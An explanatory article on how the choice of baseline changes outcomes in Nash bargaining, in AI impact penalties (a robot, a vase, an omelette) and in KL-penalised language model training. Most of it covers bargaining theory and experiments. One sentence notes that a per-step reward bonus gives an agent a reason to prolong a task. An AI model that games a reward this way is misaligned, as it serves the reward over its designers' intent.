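# Choosing the baseline in bargaining, impact penalties and KL-regularised training

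## What a baseline is and when it changes the choice

A baseline is the point from which a decision rule measures gain, loss, change or deviation. Many rules don't need one. Someone looking for the cheapest of three flats, for example, only has to compare the rents. Other rules score each option by its distance from a baseline, so whoever applies such a rule has to choose the baseline.

At least three fields use rules that need a baseline. Nash bargaining scores an agreement by how much each party gains over the payoff it would get if the talks failed. In AI safety research, an impact penalty lowers a machine's score in proportion to how far the machine has changed its environment from a baseline state. In language model training, a KL penalty lowers a model's score for drifting away from a reference policy, usually an earlier version of the same model. In all three, changing the baseline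 can change which option scores best, even if the options stay the same. In some other rules, the baseline cancels out of the arithmetic and doesn't affect the choice.

### Utility and its arbitrary zero

Decision theorists describe what a person wants with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the person likes better. Under uncertainty, the standard theory ranks options by expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone's preferences among gambles can be described this way if they meet a few consistency conditions. One condition is transitivity, which means that a person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk also prefers tea to milk. They also proved that the utility function is unique except for its unit and its zero point. The textbook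 *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares this to temperature. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and 20 is 68, so "twice as hot" has no meaning on these scales, although both agree on which of two temperature differences is larger.

In an example from Arbital's *Utility function*, someone gets utility 0 from no ice cream, 5 from vanilla and 8 from chocolate. An even chance of chocolate or nothing is then worth 4, vanilla for certain 5, and a 70 per cent chance of chocolate 5.6, so the person chooses the last. Adding 5 to every utility makes the scores 9, 10 and 10.6, and doubling every utility makes them 8, 10 and 11.2, so neither changes the order.

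The reason is short. Probabilities add up to 1, so adding a constant b to every outcome raises the expected utility of every option by exactly b:

E[u + b] = E[u] + b

Adding the same constant to every option's utility doesn't change which option is ahead or by how much. A single expected-utility maximiser therefore needs no baseline, and it makes no sense to ask how much utility an option "really" has, only how much more it has than an alternative, such as getting nothing. The choice of zero starts to matter when a rule does more than average and compare utilities, for instance when it multiplies one person's utility by another's.

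### Agents, states, policies, rewards and feasible sets

An agent is whatever makes the choices, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a program. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the idea with a thermostat that learns by trial and error to keep a room at 70°F. This example is simple enough to use in defining the next three terms too.

A state describes the agent's environment at one moment, in as much detail as the problem requires. For the thermostat, the state is the room temperature, say 65°F. The agent sets the heater to on or off, and that action and the physics of the room together produce the next state.

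A policy, written π, is a rule, possibly random, for choosing the agent's action in each situation. "Turn the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F" is a policy. A language model is also a policy if we treat the prompt as the state and the whole reply as the action, because the model assigns a probability to each possible reply to a given prompt.

A reward is a number attached to what the agent does, and training adjusts the policy to collect more of it. The thermostat earns 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Reward descends from utility, as Lambert's history of the idea shows, but utility describes preferences somebody already has, while a designer chooses the reward to instruct the agent and can get it wrong. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT, the reward is itself an estimate from a second model, which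 developers train to predict which replies people will prefer.

A feasible set is the collection of outcomes that the parties can reach. Bargaining theorists plot it as a set of points, with one person's utility on each axis. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of the European Union and a candidate country negotiating over a tariff, where each possible tariff gives one point. Lotteries also count, so a couple who can toss a coin to choose between the park and the cinema can reach the point halfway between the two. Theorists therefore usually assume that the set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The most important part of the set's edge is the Pareto frontier, the feasible outcomes at which no one can gain without someone else losing.

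### The three objectives

| Rule | What it maximises | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Nash bargaining | (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂) | the disagreement point (d₁, d₂) |
| Impact penalty | r − λ·d(s, s′) | the baseline state s′ |
| KL penalty | E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) | the reference policy π_ref |

In the Nash product, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), u₁ and u₂ are the utilities that two people get from a proposed agreement, and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities if they reach none. The rule selects the agreement with the largest product from the feasible agreements that leave neither person below the disagreement point. Nash (1950) derived it in *The Bargaining Problem* from a short list of conditions that a solution should satisfy. In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack barter small goods, and each keeps what he has if they make no deal. The best trade gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gives Bill a pen,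 a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. Nash wrote the product as u₁u₂ because he set both utilities to zero at the disagreement point, so they are already measured from the baseline.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses the second objective, with β in place of λ. Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent has brought about, and s′ is the baseline state. The deviation measure d is a function, unrelated to d₁ and d₂ above, that turns the difference between the two states into a number, and λ sets how heavily that number counts. In two of the paper's examples, a robot crossing a room could save a moment by walking through a vase, and a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. Both acts are irreversible, but a sensible λ makes the penalty larger than the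 reward for saving a moment and smaller than the reward for making the omelette.

In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) add to the baseline and the measure a model that predicts what an action will do, since the agent has to estimate its impact before acting. They call the baseline state the "default world". It might be the agent's starting state, or the state that would exist if the agent had never acted or had skipped only its last action.

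In the third objective, E[r] is the average reward of replies drawn from π, the policy in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each possible reply y to a prompt:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) · log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The KL divergence is zero when the policies agree, and it grows large when π often gives replies that are very rare under π_ref. Suppose a prompt has two possible replies, π_ref gives each half the time, and π gives the first 90 per cent of the time. The divergence is then 0.9·log(1.8) + 0.1·log(0.2), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Swapping the two policies gives 0.51. Engineers still call it "KL distance", though Lambert points out that it lacks the formal properties of a distance. The reference policy is usually a frozen copy of the starting model, according to *Probe with Participation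 Trophies* (2026), and the policy that maximises the whole objective is a reweighted version of that copy.

Each penalty has a coefficient that sets its strength, and setting that coefficient to zero removes the baseline. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that at β = 0 the objective depends only on expected reward and no longer on the original model. Setting λ to zero removes s′ in the same way. Lambert reports that most RLHF systems still use a KL penalty as of 2026, but that many developers of reasoning models, which train at length on problems with checkable answers, have removed it. Nash's rule has no such coefficient, so anyone who uses it has a baseline, whether or not they have thought about it.

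### One pair of options, two zero points

Suppose two people must choose between option A, which gives them utilities (10, 2), and option B, which gives them (6, 5). Both options are on the Pareto frontier, since moving from A to B lowers the first person's utility by 4 and raises the second person's by 3.

The sum of the utilities favours A, by 12 to 11. Measuring each person's gain from a baseline doesn't change which option wins, because it subtracts the same d₁ + d₂ from both totals. But the baseline can change which option has the larger product of gains.

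| Disagreement point | Gains under A | Product for A | Gains under B | Product for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 10 and 2 | 20 | 6 and 5 | 30 | B |
| (5, 0) | 5 and 2 | 10 | 1 and 5 | 5 | A |

A and B are the same in every row, and only the first person's fallback changes, which is what that person gets if the two fail to agree. With a fallback of 5, the first person gains almost nothing from B, and a gain that close to zero makes B's product small. Expanding both products shows that A wins whenever 3d₁ − 4d₂ is greater than 10. If d₂ is zero, the first person's fallback, d₁, has to be more than 3⅓.

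If the two can also agree on a lottery between A and B, moving the baseline can change the probability of A gradually instead of switching the choice from one option to the other. The product is largest when A has probability 1/12 with a baseline of (0, 0), and 17/24 with a baseline of (5, 0).

The Nash rule's choice does not depend on the arbitrary zero or scale of each person's utility. Adding 100 to all of the first person's utilities, including that of the fallback, turns d₁ into d₁ + 100 and u₁ into u₁ + 100, so the gain u₁ − d₁ stays the same. Stretching the scale doesn't change the choice either. In the tariff negotiation, Kıbrıs doubles the European Union's utilities and the rule still selects the same tariff. The choice does depend on which outcome counts as the fallback, and that is a question about the world or about ethics, which rescaling cannot settle.

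The sum doesn't depend on the baseline, but it does depend on the units. Doubling the second person's utilities changes A to (10, 4) and B to (6, 10), although the preferences they describe are the same. B now has the larger sum, 16 to 14, while the product still selects B from (0, 0) and A from (5, 0). *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* points out that people could manipulate a sum by declaring their utilities on a different scale. Replacing the product with the sum therefore removes the need for a baseline only if there is some other way to compare one person's utility with another's.

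### Why the baseline does not cancel

Multiplying out the Nash product shows what the disagreement point is doing:

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂) = u₁u₂ − d₂u₁ − d₁u₂ + d₁d₂

The last term is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The two middle terms depend on the option, because each is one person's utility multiplied by the other person's fallback, with a minus sign. A better fallback for the first person therefore counts directly against outcomes that are good for the second.

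An impact penalty needs s′ for a simpler reason, which is that it measures a distance between two states. Suppose, in the robot and vase example again, that the shortcut earns 10, the detour earns 9, λ is 1, and the deviation measure puts a distance of 3 between a room with a whole vase and a room with a broken one. If the vase is whole in s′, the shortcut scores 7 and the detour scores 9, so the robot takes the detour and the vase survives. Now suppose s′ is the room as it was last week, before the owner mended the vase. The shortcut then scores 10 and the detour 6, so the same penalty at the same strength now favours breaking the vase.

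A log ratio needs a second distribution in the same way. Suppose the first of two replies earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0, and a policy's score is its expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from a reference policy, with β = 1. Compare a policy that gives the first reply 90 per cent of the time with one that gives it 50 per cent of the time. If the reference policy splits evenly between the replies, the 90 per cent policy scores higher, at 0.53 against 0.50. If the reference policy gives the first reply only 10 per cent of the time, the 90 per cent policy scores lower, at −0.86 against −0.01.

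The zero of the reward, by contrast, does cancel in both penalised objectives. Adding a constant to r raises every option equally, provided all options last equally long. If an agent can prolong a task, a bonus for every step gives it a reason to do so. Confusingly, machine learning also uses the word "baseline" for this kind of constant. Many training algorithms sample some replies and use their rewards to estimate how to adjust the policy. Before making the estimate, they subtract a number from each reward, often the average reward of the other replies to the same prompt. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives the proof that this leaves the average adjustment unchanged, provided the number does not depend on the reply in question. The subtraction makes the estimate less noisy but, unlike a reference policy, does not change the goal of training.

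If a baseline does not cancel out when options are compared, it matters what the baseline rewards and who can influence it. In the choice between A and B, moving the disagreement point from (0, 0) to (5, 0) gains the first person 4 units, which gives them a motive to find a better fallback or fake one. The second person has a motive to do the same, and a fallback worth 1.5 is enough to change the choice back to B. The robot's s′ depends on which real or imagined moment its designer told it to use for comparison. The developer picks the reference policy, and the new model can keep any bad behaviour that policy already has without adding to the KL penalty.

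## How the disagreement point moves the Nash bargaining solution

### Nash's problem and his four axioms

In his 1950 paper, Nash sought to determine what the chance to bargain is worth to each of two people. He assumed that both are rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes. He also assumed that neither can affect the other's welfare without the other's consent, which leaves threats out of the model.

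In modern notation, a bargaining problem is a pair (S, d), where S is the feasible set and d is the disagreement point. At least one point in S must be better than d for both people. An agreement needs both people's consent, but either person can bring about d alone by refusing everything else. A bargaining rule takes any such pair and returns one point of S, using no other information. A wage negotiation and a dispute over a garden fence therefore get the same answer if they have the same S and d. The answer also doesn't depend on how someone came by a good fallback, such as through saving or inheritance.

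Kıbrıs separates two uses of such a rule. Nash offered his to describe what rational bargainers would agree on, but an arbitrator could also use it to recommend a fair deal. An axiom is a property that the rule should have under one or both uses, and Nash used four axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires | A rule it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | The agreement lies on the Pareto frontier | Always settle for d |
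| Symmetry | If S and d look the same from both sides, both people get the same utility | Hold the second person to their fallback and give the first everything else |
| Scale invariance | Changing the zero or unit of someone's utility doesn't change the actual agreement | Give both people the same number of units above d |
| Contraction independence | If some options disappear but the chosen one and d remain, the choice stays the same | Give both people the same fraction of their largest possible gain |

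If the frontier has no flat or vertical stretches, each rule in the last column satisfies the other three axioms, so none of the four is redundant.

The last axiom, which economists often call "independence of irrelevant alternatives", is the most disputed because they disagree about whether the lost alternatives are irrelevant. Nash argued that two people who consider a bargain fair among many possible bargains should be willing to agree in advance to ignore some of the others. The usual objection is that an option nobody chooses can still show how much one side could have asked for.

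### Why the axioms lead to a product

Osborne's lecture slides, *ECO2030* (2018), introduce the axioms one at a time. Pareto optimality and symmetry determine the solution only for problems that are symmetric between the two players. Scale invariance extends the solution to stretched or shifted versions of those problems, and contraction independence extends it to all other problems.

1. Let z be the point of S with the largest product of gains. Shift and stretch the two utility scales so that d becomes (0, 0) and z becomes (1, 1). Scale invariance permits this, and z still has the largest product, which is now 1.
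2. No point of S can now have utilities that add up to more than 2. Suppose (1.6, 0.6) were in S. Since S is convex, the point a tenth of the way there from (1, 1) would be in S too. That point is (1.06, 0.96), and its product is about 1.018, which contradicts step 1.
3. Draw a larger, symmetric set that contains S and has the line u₁ + u₂ = 2 as its frontier. Pareto optimality and symmetry select (1, 1) from this set.
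4. S lies inside the larger set and contains (1, 1), so contraction independence selects (1, 1) from S as well. Reversing the stretching in step 1 turns (1, 1) back into z.

None of the four axioms covers what should happen when a fallback improves. Contraction independence applies only to problems with the same d, and scale invariance transforms d and S together. The effect of a better fallback follows only from all four axioms together, so someone could accept each one without noticing how much the disagreement point will affect the solution.

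As in the earlier choice between options A and B, rescaling someone's utilities also rescales their fallback and does not change the ranking of agreements, but moving the disagreement point d alone can change it.

### Splitting 100

Suppose two people divide 100 units of money, and each person's utility is simply the money they receive. The first gets x₁ and the second gets 100 − x₁, so the Nash rule maximises

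(x₁ − d₁)(100 − x₁ − d₂)

Setting the derivative with respect to x₁ to zero gives

(100 − x₁ − d₂) − (x₁ − d₁) = 0

which means that the two gains are equal. Solving for x₁ gives

x₁ = (100 + d₁ − d₂)/2

The same formula can be written as x₁ = d₁ + (100 − d₁ − d₂)/2. Each person first gets an amount equal to their fallback, and then the two split the rest equally. This requires d₁ + d₂ to be less than 100, because otherwise nothing is left to split.

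With d = (0, 0), the split is 50/50. With d = (40, 0), it is 70/30, where each person gains 30 and the product of the gains is 900. An even split would give gains of 10 and 50, with a product of 500. The first person gets 20 more units because of their fallback, although neither person ends up using it. If both have a fallback of 40, the split returns to 50/50, since only the difference between the fallbacks matters.

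The second person might object that an even split already gives the first more than 40, so there is no need to pay 20 more. Some models treat an outside option differently from what a person receives while talks continue, so whether the objection works depends on which of these the 40 is. Nash's rule has a single disagreement point and doesn't distinguish between them.

### Risk aversion and bargaining weights

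The formula assumes that 20 units of money are worth twice as much as 10. Many people value extra money less as they get more of it, which makes them risk-averse. Suppose the second person's utility is the square root of the money they receive. A coin toss between 0 and 100 then has an expected utility of 5, the same as 25 for certain, although the toss pays 50 on average.

If neither person has a fallback, the Nash rule now maximises x₁√(100 − x₁). The maximum is at x₁ = 66.7, which leaves the second person 33.3. At an even split, one more unit for the first person raises their utility by 2 per cent and lowers the second person's by about 1 per cent, so the product rises. At 66.7 both figures are about 1.5 per cent, so a small move in either direction no longer raises the product. The lecture slides *Behavioural Economics* describe Nash's solution as a generalisation of equal gains to curved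 frontiers. At the solution on such a frontier, a small move changes the two gains by equal and opposite percentages.

The tilt towards the less cautious person is general. Kıbrıs cites a 1981 proof by Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler that a bargainer's Nash payoff rises when the opponent becomes more risk-averse. So if a mediator applied the Nash rule to the utilities two people declared, each would do best to declare the least risk-averse version of their preferences. If they were dividing a single good, both would claim to be risk-neutral and the split would return to 50/50.

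A third way to tilt the split is to give the two gains different weights. The weighted Nash rule maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p (u₂ − d₂)^(1−p)

where p is between 0 and 1 and stands for the first person's bargaining power. Setting p to ½ selects the same agreement as the ordinary product. The weighted rules satisfy all of Nash's axioms except symmetry. When utility is money, the first person gets

x₁ = d₁ + p(100 − d₁ − d₂)

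so the weight changes how the two share the surplus, while the disagreement point determines how much surplus there is.

With p = ⅔ and no fallbacks, the first person again gets 66.7. Two risk-neutral people with equal weights reach the same split if the first has a fallback of 33.3. We therefore can't tell from a single two-to-one split whether the cause is caution, power or a better fallback. We learn more by seeing how the split changes when a fallback changes. The next table gives the first person's share, with each fallback measured in money.

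| Case | No fallbacks | First has 40 | Second has 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility is money, equal weights | 50 | 70 | 30 |
| Second person's utility is a square root | 66.7 | 80 | 31.9 |
| Utility is money, p = ⅔ | 66.7 | 80 | 40 |

The last two rows differ only when the second person has the fallback. Caution reduces the second person's share much more when failure would leave them with nothing than when it would leave them with 40. In the square-root case, the fallback raises their share by almost 35, compared with 20 when both people are neutral towards risk.

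### Measuring from the best outcome as well as the worst

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced contraction independence and arrived at a different rule. Under this rule, each person's best payoff is the most they could get while the other receives at least their fallback. The solution is the point on the frontier where both people have covered the same fraction of the distance from their fallback to their best payoff.

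A numerical example illustrates their objection. Let d be (0, 0), and let the frontier consist of straight lines from (0, 100) to (75, 75) and from there to (100, 0). The Nash rule selects (75, 75). Suppose a new agreement worth (100, 70) becomes possible. Each person's best payoff is still 100, and whatever the first person gets, the second can now get at least as much as before. Yet the Nash rule now selects (100, 70), so the new agreement leaves the second person 5 worse off. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule raises both people's payoffs from 75 to 76.9.

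Their replacement axiom rules out such losses by requiring that a person never ends up worse off when the feasible set grows and the other person's best payoff doesn't change. Only the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule satisfies this axiom together with Nash's first three. A defender of Nash can reply that his rule is based on percentage changes, and that in this example the first person gains a third while the second loses only a fifteenth.

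The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which uses each side's best payoff, still depends on the disagreement point. When two people divide 100 and utility is money, the first person's best payoff is 100 − d₂ and the second's is 100 − d₁. Each is 100 − d₁ − d₂ above that person's fallback, so the rule gives the same formula as Nash's. The results differ when the second person's utility is the square root of money. With both fallbacks at zero, Kalai–Smorodinsky gives the first person 61.8 and Nash gives 66.7. Raising the first person's fallback to 40 increases these shares to 77.1 and 80.

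If each side's best payoff matters, it could also serve as the baseline. In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, Nalebuff describes a negotiation between his company and one 2,000 times larger, which could save the two of them $5 million by buying ingredients more cheaply. The larger company asked for 80 per cent of the savings, arguing that money mattered less to it, so it needed more dollars to gain as much utility. Nalebuff's side replied that a company that cared so little about money could easily give up 80 per cent. The larger company was equalising the two sides' gains, measured from no deal, while Nalebuff's side was equalising their sacrifices, measured from getting everything.

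Nash's rule avoids this dispute. When the frontier is a straight line, scale invariance lets us put both utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, and each person gets half whether we measure up from 0 or down from 1. The two starting points give different answers when the frontier bends. In Nalebuff's example, Abe and Bea divide one serving of broccoli. Bea wants all of it, but Abe is full after two-thirds, and neither gets any without a deal. The utilities below run from 0 for no deal to 1 for each person's best outcome.

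| Rule | Abe's portion | Bea's portion | Abe's utility | Bea's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash's axioms applied to gains | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Nash's axioms applied to sacrifices | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 2/5 | 3/5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In the second row, Bea can have a third of the serving without Abe losing anything, so only the other two-thirds is in dispute, and each gives up half of that. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the same answer from either end, because two people who have covered equal fractions of the distance also have equal fractions left.

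Nalebuff concedes that no deal is always a possible outcome, while the two people usually can't both get their ideal. That is a good reason to measure from the no-deal outcome when predicting what people will accept, since either of them can force it by refusing. It is a weaker reason when an arbitrator is looking for a fair split, because people judge an offer both by what it gives them and by what it asks them to give up. The experiments Nalebuff cites had mixed results. Nydegger and Owen's subjects in 1974 came closer to equal sacrifices, while in a game that Roth and Malouf reported in 1979, eight of nine results were at or near equal gains.

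Nalebuff blames contraction independence. Nash's argument for giving Abe half the broccoli begins with an imaginary Abe who wants the whole serving. That problem is symmetric, so each person gets half, and by the axiom the real Abe gets half too. In effect, Abe gets credit for conceding broccoli he never wanted. The argument from sacrifices has a similar flaw, because it adds imaginary deals that Abe would refuse because they are worse for him than no deal. Nalebuff therefore applies the axiom only when each side's best payoff stays the same and neither side would refuse any of the options.

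Under this restriction the argument for the second row fails. Adding one further axiom then leads to Kalai–Smorodinsky, while adding a different one leads to the rule that maximises the sum of the 0-to-1 utilities, which gives Abe two-thirds of the serving. Both rules give the same answer from both ends. *On perspective invariance in bargaining* (2026) restricts contraction independence in another way and obtains an extension of Nash's solution that also has this property. Requiring the same answer from both ends is therefore not enough to decide between Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky.

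### How people respond to fallbacks in experiments

Experimenters can test the formula for splitting 100. If it holds, each extra unit of a person's own fallback raises their share by half a unit, and each extra unit of the opponent's fallback lowers it by the same amount.

Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, had people bargain over a fixed sum for many rounds, with changing opponents. In each round the experimenters drew new disagreement payoffs at random, usually higher for one person than for the other, and told both people the payoffs and the sum. Random draws matter because outside the laboratory, people with high disagreement payoffs may also be better negotiators.

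The experiment used two bargaining procedures, the Nash demand game and a related game of unstructured bargaining. In the Nash demand game, both people name a demand at the same time. If the cake can cover both demands, each person receives what they asked for. Otherwise, each receives their disagreement payoff.

Under both procedures, subjects responded about half as much as the theory predicts, both to their own disagreement payoff and to their opponent's. A subject's share rose by about a quarter of a unit for each unit of their own disagreement payoff, compared with half a unit in the formula above. A subject with a disagreement payoff of 40 facing someone with a payoff of zero would get about 60 of the 100, where Nash's rule gives 70. The shortfall appeared in both early and late rounds, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation. Moderate changes in the stakes didn't remove it.

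Risk aversion changes how strongly the Nash solution responds to a fallback, but Anbarci and Feltovich show mathematically that standard expected-utility models can't produce the shortfall even with risk aversion included. They also tried quantal-response equilibrium, a model in which people make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lose them more. It had mixed success at best. A simple model in which people also care about what the other person gets could explain the main results.

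When d = (40, 0), a dislike of falling behind can weaken the fallback's effect on the split, but plain generosity does not. Suppose both people value a unit of the other's money at the same fixed fraction of a unit of their own. The Nash split is still 70/30, because this generosity also changes how each of them values disagreement. If instead the second person loses an extra half unit of utility for every unit by which they end up behind the first, the split moves to 62.5/37.5.

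Subjects in the 2013 experiment had not earned their disagreement payoffs, which may have made them reluctant to use those payoffs to bargain for more. Anbarci describes another experiment in which people did earn them. In about a quarter of cases, one person's disagreement payoff was worth more than half the cake, so an even split would have left that person worse off than no deal. People responded least to their disagreement payoffs in the demand game when neither person had such a high payoff. They responded more in unstructured bargaining, but still less than the theory predicts.

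## Which fallback counts: delay, breakdown, outside options and imagined bargains

If two people are dividing 100 and only the first has a fallback, worth 40, Nash's formula gives the first person 70. But the second person may be able to insist on an even split, depending on how the first would get the 40. The first person might receive it during the talks, after an accident ends them, or only by walking out. Nash's axioms don't distinguish between these cases because they describe the result of bargaining, not the process. Economists had to model the talks offer by offer to tell the cases apart.

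### Alternating offers

Ariel Rubinstein solved the standard model in 1982. Two people want to divide 100. The first proposes a split, and the second accepts or refuses. After each refusal, a month passes and the person who refused makes the next proposal, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each person values money that arrives a month later at only a fraction δ of the same money now, so with δ = 0.9, 50 next month is worth 45 today. If they never agree, both get nothing.

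One bargainer could vow to refuse anything below 90, and if the other believed the vow, they would do best to give in. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), a survey, rules out empty vows by looking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a pair of plans in which each person's plan is the best reply to the other's from every point in the game onwards, including points the two never reach. A plan to refuse a good offer fails this test if the person would rather accept the offer once it was made.

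Let x be what the first person keeps when they make the proposal, and y what they get when the second person makes it.

1. If the second person refuses, they can propose next month and keep 100 − y. That is worth δ₂(100 − y) today, so the first person offers exactly this much: 100 − x = δ₂(100 − y).
2. If the first person refuses, they can propose next month and keep x. The second person therefore offers them y = δ₁x.
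3. Putting the second equation into the first gives

x = 100(1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂)

When both have δ = 0.9, the first person proposes 52.6 for themselves and 47.4 for the other, who accepts at once. If the second person is less patient, with δ₂ = 0.8, the first gets 71.4. What each would lose by waiting determines the split, even though neither waits.

No other split is an equilibrium. Avner Shaked and John Sutton proved this by looking at the best and worst results each person could get in any equilibrium. The most the second person could get after a refusal limits what the first has to offer, and the least the first could get after a refusal limits what the second can keep. Only one pair of numbers satisfies both limits.

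The proposer's small advantage comes from the month's delay. If the two can exchange an offer every day and their monthly δ is still 0.9, the first person gets 50.1, and the advantage disappears as the gap between offers shrinks to zero. *On Equilibria of N-seller and N-buyer Bargaining Games* (2015) describes another way to remove the advantage, which is to have the two bid for the right to go first. Differences in patience still matter when offers are rapid. With monthly δ values of 0.9 and 0.8, the first person's share falls only from 71.4 to 67.9 as the gap shrinks to zero.

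The result changes if each month of waiting costs each person a fixed sum instead of a fraction of their share. The person with the lower cost then gets all or nearly all of the 100, however small the difference. If a third person joins and takes turns with the others, the answer may no longer be unique. In an example by Shaked, any three-way split can be an equilibrium when δ is at least ½.

### Why the parties want to settle

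Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compared this game with one in which nobody minds waiting but the talks may collapse. Two people negotiating over a house might worry that another buyer will take it, for example. After each refusal there is a probability p that the talks end for good, and then the two get breakdown payoffs b₁ and b₂. Refusing an offer is now a gamble between the breakdown payoff and a chance to make the next proposal, so the two conditions become

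y − b₁ = (1 − p)(x − b₁)

(100 − x) − b₂ = (1 − p)(100 − y − b₂)

A refusal now shrinks each person's gain over their breakdown payoff, whereas in the first game it shrank their whole share. Suppose the breakdown payoffs are 40 and 0 and p is 0.1. The first person gets 71.6 when they propose and 68.4 when the other does. In both cases the proposer gains 31.6 over their breakdown payoff and the other person gains 28.4, so the Nash product, which is the product of these gains, is about 898. As p falls, both proposals approach a 70/30 split, where the Nash product reaches its maximum of 900.

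The same argument works when the frontier is curved. Dividing one condition by the other cancels 1 − p and shows that the two proposals have equal Nash products. They lie on opposite sides of the point with the largest product, so if they converge, they must converge to that point. The 1986 paper concludes that, "with the proper disagreement point chosen", both games approach the Nash solution as delay and risk become negligible.

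If the parties settle because they are impatient, the disagreement point is what they receive during an impasse. Binmore and colleagues use the example of a strike in their survey. Suppose a firm and its workers are dividing 100 a week, and during a strike the workers get 20 a week in strike pay while the firm earns nothing. If both sides are equally patient, the workers end up with 60 a week. When the parties settle for fear that talks will break down, the disagreement point is instead what they would have after a breakdown.

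The motive for settling also affects which utilities belong in the Nash product. If people settle because talks might break down, the utilities describe their attitudes to gambles, as in Nash's theory, and the two gains have equal weight. If they settle because they are impatient, the utilities describe how they trade money against delay, and the more patient person's gain gets a larger exponent.

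Many negotiators are both impatient and worried about a breakdown. For them the survey gives a formula that puts the disagreement point in between. Let λ be the rate at which breakdowns occur and ρᵢ the rate at which person i discounts the future, and suppose that an endless impasse is worth nothing. Then

dᵢ = λbᵢ/(λ + ρᵢ)

A breakdown payoff of 40 counts as a fallback of 20 if λ equals ρ, and as 30 if λ is three times ρ. If both people discount at the same rate and the second has no breakdown payoff, the first gets 60 with a fallback of 20 and 65 with a fallback of 30. Someone can therefore lose bargaining strength when breakdowns become less likely, even if their breakdown payoff stays the same.

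### Outside options as floors

An outside option differs from a breakdown payoff because its holder has to decide to take it. Suppose two people are dividing 100, and the first could leave for a deal worth 30 elsewhere. They are equally patient, exchange offers quickly and receive nothing while they negotiate, so without the option they would split 50/50. The first person can threaten to leave unless they get 65 (the 30 plus half of the remaining 70), but leaving would give them 30 instead of 50, so the second person ignores the threat and the split stays at 50/50.

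If the deal elsewhere is worth 60, the first person would leave rather than accept 50. The second person therefore has to offer 60, and still keeps 40, which is better than nothing. But the second person doesn't need to offer 80, because the first gains nothing by leaving once offered 60. The outside option sets a minimum for its holder's share.

| Outside option | Holder's share if the option is the disagreement point | Holder's share in the strategic model |
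|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 65 | 50 |
| 40 | 70 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 |

In the middle column, each extra unit of the option adds half a unit to the holder's share. In the last column, an extra unit adds nothing while the option is below 50 and a full unit once it is above 50. If both people's options add up to more than 100, there is no deal.

The floor and the disagreement point can both matter in the same negotiation. In the strike example, the workers get 60 because of their strike pay. A job elsewhere that pays 30 doesn't change this, but one that pays 70 raises their share to 70. The person whose opponent has a fallback of 40 is right to insist on an even split if the 40 is an outside option. If it is a breakdown payoff, and fear of breakdown drives the talks, the opponent can hold out for 70.

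Economists and legal scholars have often ignored the distinction. According to the 1989 survey, models of wage negotiation commonly use what the parties could get elsewhere as the disagreement point. Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, makes the same complaint about legal scholarship, where authors often assume that the parties split the joint benefit of a deal equally. Wickelgren argues that most legal bargaining involves outside options, and shows how a more suitable model would change the results of several earlier articles.

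The floor result depends on when a person can leave. In the usual model, they can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other person always has a last chance to save the deal. Shaked studied fast telephone markets, in which a person can hang up as soon as the other refuses their offer. They can then call an offer final, and the other person believes them in some equilibria but not in others. The survey also describes it as worrying that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options using a somewhat different model.

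Bargainers may also not know each other's fallbacks. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) asks whether any procedure could give people with better fallbacks a larger expected payoff and still always reach the Pareto frontier. None can if the frontier is a straight line or if the two people's fallbacks are statistically independent. In either case, each person's expected payoff has to be the same whatever their fallback is worth. Anyone can claim to have had a better offer, so if the claim alone brought a larger share, people with poor fallbacks would make it too. A procedure could test claims by letting some talks fail, but then it would no longer be efficient.

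In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the predictions in the table's two columns against each other in the laboratory. The conventional prediction uses the outside option as the disagreement point, while the strategic model treats the option as irrelevant unless its holder would otherwise leave. The most informative cases are those where the option is worth less than half the total, because only the conventional prediction then gives its holder more than half. The strategic prediction performed well compared with the conventional one.

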